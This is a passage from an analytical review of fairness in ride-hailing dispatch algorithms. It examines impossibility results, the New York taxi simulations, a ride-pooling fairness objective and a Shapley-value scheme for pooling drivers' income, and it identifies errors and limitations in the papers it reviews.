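Their second impossibility result concerns a conflict between group fairness and individual fairness on the same side of the market. In one example, two drivers belong to the same group, and a single request is worth 1 to the first driver and 9 to the second. Group fairness depends on the group's average benefit, so the best choice is always to send the second driver, for a total benefit of 9. Individual fairness requires a lottery in which the first driver gets the trip 90 percent of the time. Each driver then has an expected benefit of 0.9, for a total of 1.8,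 a fifth of the maximum.

The ratios in this lottery are 0.2 for group fairness and 1 for individual fairness, which add up to 1.2. The sum approaches 1 only as the second driver's benefit grows without bound, and with a benefit of 99 it is 1.02. The example also depends on comparing benefits between people. The lottery heavily favours the first driver because that driver gains little from the trip.

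The proof for riders does not fit the paper's definition of individual fairness. It uses one driver and two equally common rider types, and it treats each type as an individual. Under the paper's definition, a platform could serve only the type that benefits more, give every round nearly the same chance of the one trip, and come close to the maximum on both measures. The conflict is still real, and a small change to the example shows it. If the first round always brings a rider who gains 1 and the second always brings a rider who gains 9, the numbers are the same as for the two drivers.

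### The New York test

The test uses taxi records from the same hour that the 2020 paper used. In each of 100 trials, the authors sampled 49 drivers and 172 requests and ran the algorithm 100 times. They set drivers' patience to 3 and riders' patience to 1 or 2 at random, and randomly assigned 70 percent of riders and drivers to the advantaged group. The acceptance probabilities were 0.6 when both sides were advantaged, 0.3 when both were disadvantaged and 0.1 for mixed pairs. A randomly chosen driver accepts an advantaged rider 45 percent of the time and a disadvantaged one 16 percent of the time, a gap that the 2020 test accidentally left out.

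The authors compared TSGF with three greedy rules. Greedy-O picks the driver with the highest expected profit for the request. Since profit depends only on trip length, this is the driver most likely to accept. Greedy-R picks the driver with the highest expected benefit to the rider. Greedy-D finds the group of drivers that has done worst so far and picks the driver in it who would benefit most. All three try further drivers until one accepts or the rider's patience runs out.

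| Method | Profit | Driver fairness | Rider fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSGF, profit plan only | 0.595 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| TSGF, driver plan only | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.440 |
| TSGF, rider plan only | 0.252 | 0.353 | 0.574 |
| Greedy-O | 0.431 | 0.549 | 0.503 |
| Greedy-D | 0.371 | 0.609 | 0.563 |
| Greedy-R | 0.316 | 0.504 | 0.513 |

Switching from the profit plan to the driver plan reduces simulated profit by 13 percent, while switching to the rider plan reduces it by 58 percent. The smaller loss under the driver plan may not generalize, because the drivers' benefit includes trip length, which is also the measure of profit. A plan that helps drivers will therefore usually favour profitable trips. If drivers cared more about getting home or avoiding certain areas, helping them and making a profit would overlap less.

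The rider plan ignores trip length, but that cannot explain its whole loss, because Greedy-O also ignores it and earned 0.431. The rider plan probably loses more because it has to make many assignments for disadvantaged riders that end in refusal. It is also worse for drivers than the plan that considers only profit.

When TSGF ignores one side, that side does worse. Driver fairness was 0.387 when the weight was split evenly between profit and riders, and rider fairness was 0.41 when it was split evenly between profit and drivers. Giving profit half the weight and each side a quarter raised both ratios to around 0.5.

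TSGF compares less favourably with the greedy rules. Esmaeili and colleagues write that it does better except for a "small under-performance" against Greedy-D, but they compare each pair of methods on only one aim. Each greedy rule beats the matching TSGF plan on two of the three measures. Greedy-D is fairer than the driver plan to both drivers and riders but earns less profit. Greedy-O earns the same profit as the equal mix of profit and rider plans and is almost as fair to riders, while its driver fairness is 0.549, compared with 0.387 for the mix.

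The authors reply that Greedy-D has no weights for balancing the three aims. That is true of the rule as tested, but a platform could easily use Greedy-D for some requests and the profit plan for the rest, and vary the proportion. TSGF's real advantage is its proved minimum, which none of the greedy rules has here. But Greedy-D responds to how each group has done so far, while TSGF follows plans based on averages. Similarly, in Xu and Xu's own test, a greedy rule that always favoured the driver type with the lowest matching rate seemed to be the fairest method throughout.

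The fairness ratios also depend on a constant whose value the authors do not report. A rider's benefit is the negative of the pick-up distance, so a rider who gets no car would score 0, which is better than almost any rider who gets one. The authors write that they "scale the utilities by a constant" to avoid negative values. Multiplying by a positive constant would leave the values negative, and multiplying by a negative one would give the most distant pick-ups the highest scores. They presumably added the constant instead.

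Adding a constant changes the ratios. For example, two pick-ups 1 and 3 kilometres away are worth −1 and −3. Adding 4 makes them worth 3 and 1, so the distant pick-up is worth a third of the near one. Adding 10 makes them worth 9 and 7, which raises that share to 78 percent. The larger the constant, the less distance matters, until the measure is little more than a count of rides. The rider and driver ratios are therefore hard to compare with those from other papers, and a different constant could change which method looks fairest. The profit ratios don't have this problem, since trip lengths are already positive.

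The pick-up distances are artificial too. The taxi data do not show where a driver was when a rider asked for a car, so the authors placed the driver at a random point near the start of each trip. The test covers only group fairness under fixed arrivals, so it provides no evidence about TSGF's individual or time-varying versions.

### Better guarantees since 2023

Research published in 2026 has improved on parts of this problem, though none of the results below covers the platform, drivers and riders together. The largest improvement is for drivers. *Fairness Maximization among Offline Agents in Online-Matching Markets* (2023), by Ma, Xu and Xu, guaranteed 0.725 of the best possible individual fairness and 0.719 of the best possible group fairness. Dütting and colleagues raised both to about 0.82. Their method can follow any plan made with hindsight and gives each driver at least 82 percent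 of the matches the plan would give that driver on average. Because this holds for each driver, it also holds for the worst-off driver or group.

They have no version of the method that runs fast enough for large problems. Their result also counts every match equally and can't extend to trips with different values, as in TSGF's profit goal. Dütting and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee even 0.703 of the total value in that case.

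Guarantees for riders who accept several failed attempts have also improved. The greedy rule in *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* guarantees 0.5 of the best total value, compared with 0.18 for TSGF's profit plan, but TSGF addresses a harder problem because its drivers can also run out of patience. The greedy rule's guarantee still holds when the number of attempts a rider will tolerate is random.

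Borst and Springer describe the trade-off between fairness and the total number of matches more precisely. They measure fairness by envy, comparing what a group receives with what it could have gained from another group's allocation. When the platform can divide items, one setting of their algorithm guarantees 0.547 on both fairness and the total, for any order of arrivals. They also prove that an algorithm with that level of fairness cannot guarantee more than about 0.59 of the total if it never leaves an item unused when someone could take it. The gap between the guarantee and the known limit is therefore small for this one-sided problem, but it is still wide for TSGF's three aims.

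## Fairness in shared rides and the redistribution of drivers' income: the 2021 paper

NAdap and TSGF treat each pairing of a driver and a request separately. That doesn't work for shared rides such as UberPool's, where a car can collect a second rider while the first is still on board, so the value of a request depends on who is already in the car and where they are going. In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson use a neural network to account for this. Unlike NAdap, their matching method has no proven minimum performance, so the evidence for it comes from simulation.

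### Matching groups of riders to cars

The platform collects requests for one minute and then matches them all together. For each car, it lists the groups of new requests that the car could serve, with at most four riders on board, pick-up delays under five minutes and drop-off delays under one minute. An integer program, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers, then picks one group for each car. The group can be empty, and no request can go to two cars. The program maximises

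$$\sum_i\sum_{f\in F^i}a^{i,f}\bigl(\Delta o_f+0.9\,V_f\bigr),$$

where $F^i$ is the list of groups open to car $i$, and $a^{i,f}$ is 1 if the car gets group $f$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\Delta o_f$ is the immediate gain in whatever the platform wants to maximise. $V_f$ is the neural network's estimate of later gains, given where the car will be and whom it will be carrying. A long trip to a quiet suburb may pay well now but have a low $V_f$, because the car will end up far from the next riders. The design comes from NeurADP, a system that Shah and two other colleagues published in 2020 to maximise the number of requests served.

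Raman and his co-authors compared four objectives. Here $n_i$ is the number of requests that driver $i$ has served or is serving, $\pi_i$ is the driver's income, and $s_j$ is the share of requests served in neighbourhood $j$.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Requests | $\sum_i n_i$ |
| Income | $\sum_i \pi_i$ |
| Rider fairness | $\sum_i \pi_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s_j)$ |
| Driver fairness | $\sum_i \pi_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)$ |

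The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for inequality.

A variance penalty can reward making people worse off, which max-min fairness never does. Suppose two drivers earn 10 and 20, so the total is 30 and the variance is 25. With $\lambda$ at two thirds, the driver-fairness score is 13.3. If the second driver's income fell to 12, the score would rise to 21.3, although neither driver would earn more.

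The program also scores each car's group as though no other car were about to earn anything. If two drivers have equal incomes and each could take a $10 trip, the program penalizes each trip for creating inequality, even though their incomes would stay equal if both trips went ahead. The distortion shrinks as the fleet grows, because one trip then has less effect on the variance.

### The New York simulation

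The simulation used New York taxi requests from March and April 2016. The authors grouped the 4,461 locations into ten neighbourhoods by latitude and longitude. They trained the networks on two or three days of data and tested them on 4 April, with fleets of 10 to 200 drivers. A trip's price was its travel time in minutes plus 5.

With 50 drivers, the driver-fairness objective served a larger share of requests than the requests objective did, both in the whole city and in the worst-served neighbourhood. With 200 drivers, the requests objective did best on both measures. At that fleet size, the driver-fairness objective narrowed the spread of incomes, but by lowering incomes at every level. The lowest-earning drivers earned no more under any other objective than under the requests objective.

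The authors suggest that equalising incomes probably steers drivers towards shorter, cheaper trips, which leaves time for more riders. A large fleet runs out of short trips. This is plausible, but they don't report trip lengths, which would test it. In an appendix caption, they mistakenly attribute the driver-fairness objective's success to having many more drivers than riders, when the main results show that it does well when drivers are scarce. The experiment under that caption agrees with the main results. With 50 drivers and a quarter of the usual demand, the objective still came first, but its lead was smaller.

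It is odd that, with 50 drivers, the objective designed to maximise the number of requests served did worse on that measure than driver fairness. An exact maximiser could not have done worse, so the learned version must have left riders unserved that a better plan would have reached. The result may therefore reflect the network's weaknesses more than any natural compatibility between fairness and profit. The comparison also favoured driver fairness, which had seven chances to do well on the test day, one for each setting of $\lambda$, while the requests objective had one. One of the seven settings was $\lambda = 0$, which makes the objective identical to plain income.

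According to the abstract, optimising for fairness "can assist profitability in certain circumstances." The evidence for this is the number of riders served, one of the paper's measures of profitability along with total income. If the explanation about short trips is right, a platform could serve more people without earning more from them.

### The Shapley value and the shared pool

Because no matching objective helped the lowest earners, the authors also proposed redistributing income among drivers at the end of each day. Each driver keeps a fraction $r$ of the day's income and pays the rest into a pool. The platform then divides the pool among drivers who have kept less than they were worth to the fleet.

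The authors measure each driver's worth by the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the drivers joined the fleet one at a time, each would raise its total income by some amount, and a driver's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. The values always add up to the total income. A fleet of 200 has far too many orders to check, so the authors estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

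The paper's worked example has three drivers, who can each serve one request, and two requests, worth $10 and $5. Drivers 1 and 2 can serve the $10 request, and drivers 2 and 3 can serve the $5 one. The drivers can join in six possible orders. Driver 1 joins first in two of them and adds $10 each time. When joining second, driver 1 adds $5 after driver 2 and $10 after driver 3. When joining last, driver 1 adds nothing, because the other two can already serve both requests. Driver 1's average contribution across the six orders is $35/6, or about $5.83.

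The paper's text correctly has driver 1 adding $10 after driver 3, but the calculation below it uses $5. The correct values are 35/6 for driver 1, 35/6 for driver 2 and 10/3 for driver 3, which add up to $15 as they should.

The payment formula contains another slip. With $v_i$ for driver $i$'s Shapley value, the scheme described in the text pays

$$q_i=r\pi_i+\frac{\max(0,\,v_i-r\pi_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\,v_j-r\pi_j)}\,(1-r)\sum_j\pi_j .$$

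The printed version begins with $rv_i$, a share of the driver's value, but in the text drivers keep a share of their income, $r\pi_i$. The proof of the minimum payment also requires $r\pi_i$, because in one step a driver with no income is assumed to keep nothing before the pool is divided.

Suppose driver 1 takes the $10 request, driver 3 takes the $5 one, driver 2 gets nothing, and each keeps half.

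| | Income | Kept | Shapley value | From the pool | Final pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.83 | 0.83 | 5.83 |
| Driver 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Driver 3 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.83 | 3.33 |

Every driver ends with exactly their Shapley value. Under the printed formula, the drivers would receive $3.75, $8.75 and $2.50, so the driver with no trips would earn the most.

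As long as no driver keeps more than their Shapley value, the shortfalls add up to exactly the size of the pool, so the pool can cover them all. In this example, that works until $r$ reaches about 0.58. At $r = 0.9$, driver 1 keeps $9 and driver 3 keeps $4.50, both more than their Shapley values, and driver 2 receives the whole pool of only $1.50.

The simulated fleet of 200 did better at high values of $r$, presumably because luck evens out over a full day of trips. For $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9, most drivers earned close to their Shapley values and still earned more if their value rose. At 0.9, a driver whose value doubled would earn 80 percent more on average.

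The authors also prove that a driver's pay is at least the smaller of $rv_i$ and $(1-r)v_i$. This guarantee, which they call a minimum wage, is a fraction of each driver's own value, not a fixed dollar amount. The fraction is one half when $r$ is 0.5 and a tenth when $r$ is 0.9. In the simulation, the worst-off driver made at least $2,500 for every $r$, while the guarantee never exceeded $1,500. Neither figure resembles a real day's wage, because the model has no shifts and prices trips by a simple formula.

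### Whether redistribution leaves profit unaffected

According to the abstract, redistribution "provably improves fairness without affecting profitability." This is correct as bookkeeping, because the pool only moves money between drivers and the day's total stays the same.

The drivers' total income may not stay the same the next day. In the example, redistribution costs driver 1 about 42 percent of the day's income and driver 3 a third. If one of them left for a rival platform, the remaining two drivers could still earn $15. If both left, driver 2 could serve only one request, and the total would fall to $10. The simulation can't show such a loss because its fleet is fixed.

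Drivers who stay might also work less. The authors prove that pay rises with a driver's value when the driver's income and the fleet's total are held constant, and they infer that nobody gains by putting in less effort. But longer hours are a burden, and if doubling one's value brings only an 80 percent raise, some drivers will decide that the last few hours aren't worth it. Steadier pay could also keep drivers who would otherwise quit after a run of bad days, so profit could rise or fall overall.

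The scheme also pays drivers for being available. Driver 2 receives $5.83 without carrying anyone, which is reasonable if the dispatcher happened to choose other drivers, but less so if driver 2 refused the trips. Drivers in this model never refuse, so it doesn't have to distinguish the two cases, but a real platform would.

### Who should choose the definition of fairness

Raman and his colleagues write that choosing a definition of fairness is "morally-laden" and needs the explicit input of stakeholders, including local governments, riders and drivers. They offer their own definitions, drawn partly from published reports of unfairness, as illustrations. The redistribution scheme involves the same kind of choice, because the algorithm cannot determine whether drivers deserve equal pay or pay in line with their contribution. In an appendix, they replace the Shapley values with equal values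 for all drivers, and incomes come out nearly equal even when drivers keep 90 percent.

People have very different ideas of what makes ride-sharing fair. In *FairVizARD*, Kumar, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers compare NeurADP with an older matching algorithm, using a table of statistics and an animated map of Manhattan. For drivers, seven participants wanted equal revenue, seven wanted high average revenue, and one wanted a guaranteed base income. For riders, 14 wanted short average detours, 11 wanted equal acceptance rates across locations, and only one mentioned the longest detour. None of the four objectives in the 2021 paper rewards shorter detours, though the matching rules limit how long a detour can be.

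Participants generally cared more about averages than about the worst case, which fits poorly with research built on max-min fairness. However, there were only 18 participants, all of whom had some graduate education and had taken an algorithms course. Drivers on low incomes might care much more about the worst case.

The map also showed patterns that the statistics had hidden. One participant saw that NeurADP underserved Inwood and Harlem, "where there are more people of color and black people," and so judged it less fair. The ten neighbourhoods in the 2021 simulation are based only on coordinates, so an average could combine a well-served area with a neglected one next to it.

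If people disagree this much, a platform needs to be able to change its definition of fairness. Doing so with the 2021 method takes a lot of computation, because every new value of $\lambda$ requires retraining the network. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, avoid retraining by adjusting only the scores that go into the integer program. Serving a rider from an underserved group adds a bonus to the score, equal to a weight times the gap between the average service rate and the group's own. If the average is 80 percent, the group's rate is 60 percent and the weight is 2, the bonus is 0.4, where serving any request is worth 1. Assigning trips to drivers with below-average incomes adds a similar bonus, scaled by the value of the trip. The platform can change the weights while the system is running.

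Kumar's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation* (2025), compares the two approaches with 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan. The 2021 driver-fairness method served noticeably fewer requests than NeurADP, which fits the earlier finding that the method's advantage disappears in larger fleets. The incentives did better, especially a version that gives bonuses to disadvantaged groups without penalising others. Of 175 combinations of settings, 15 beat NeurADP on all five measures, which were the service rate and two measures of fairness each for riders and drivers. All 15 used small weights, so in simulation a slight emphasis on fairness can make outcomes fairer without lowering the service rate.

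A follow-up, *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025), extends the idea to other measures of fairness. In its ridesharing test, inequality between drivers kept falling as the fairness weight rose.

These tests have some of the same limitations as the 2021 paper. Kumar assumes that all drivers work 24 hours a day, so equal income means equal pay for equal time. If drivers worked shifts of different lengths, the same bonus would favour someone who drove two hours over someone who drove ten. He also lists drivers who withhold participation or game the fairness rules as an open problem.

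In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people," and that these outcomes depend on the whole organisation around the algorithm. His examples include hiring software that passes bias audits although nobody has shown that it predicts job performance.

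In ride-sharing, the objection applies more to driver income than to service rates. A dispatch algorithm decides directly which car goes to which rider, so a neighbourhood's service rate is much closer to what people experience than a bias score for hiring software. But a driver's take-home pay also depends on fares, commission, fuel and hours, and a platform could equalise simulated incomes while cutting every driver's pay.

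Narayanan also argues that democratic politics should decide how much inequality to accept, and that scholars can at most try to change public opinion. He cites how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency, yet white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. He writes that a fairness formula could be used to justify almost any correction, but would not settle how much of the country's history Amazon should have to repair.

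This goes further than the 2021 paper's call for stakeholder input, which doesn't specify who would make the final decision. Adjustable weights don't settle that question. Kumar wants stakeholders to have "dials, not dictates," but unless a regulator or a contract with drivers requires otherwise, the platform sets the weights and can return the fairness weight to zero whenever profits fall.
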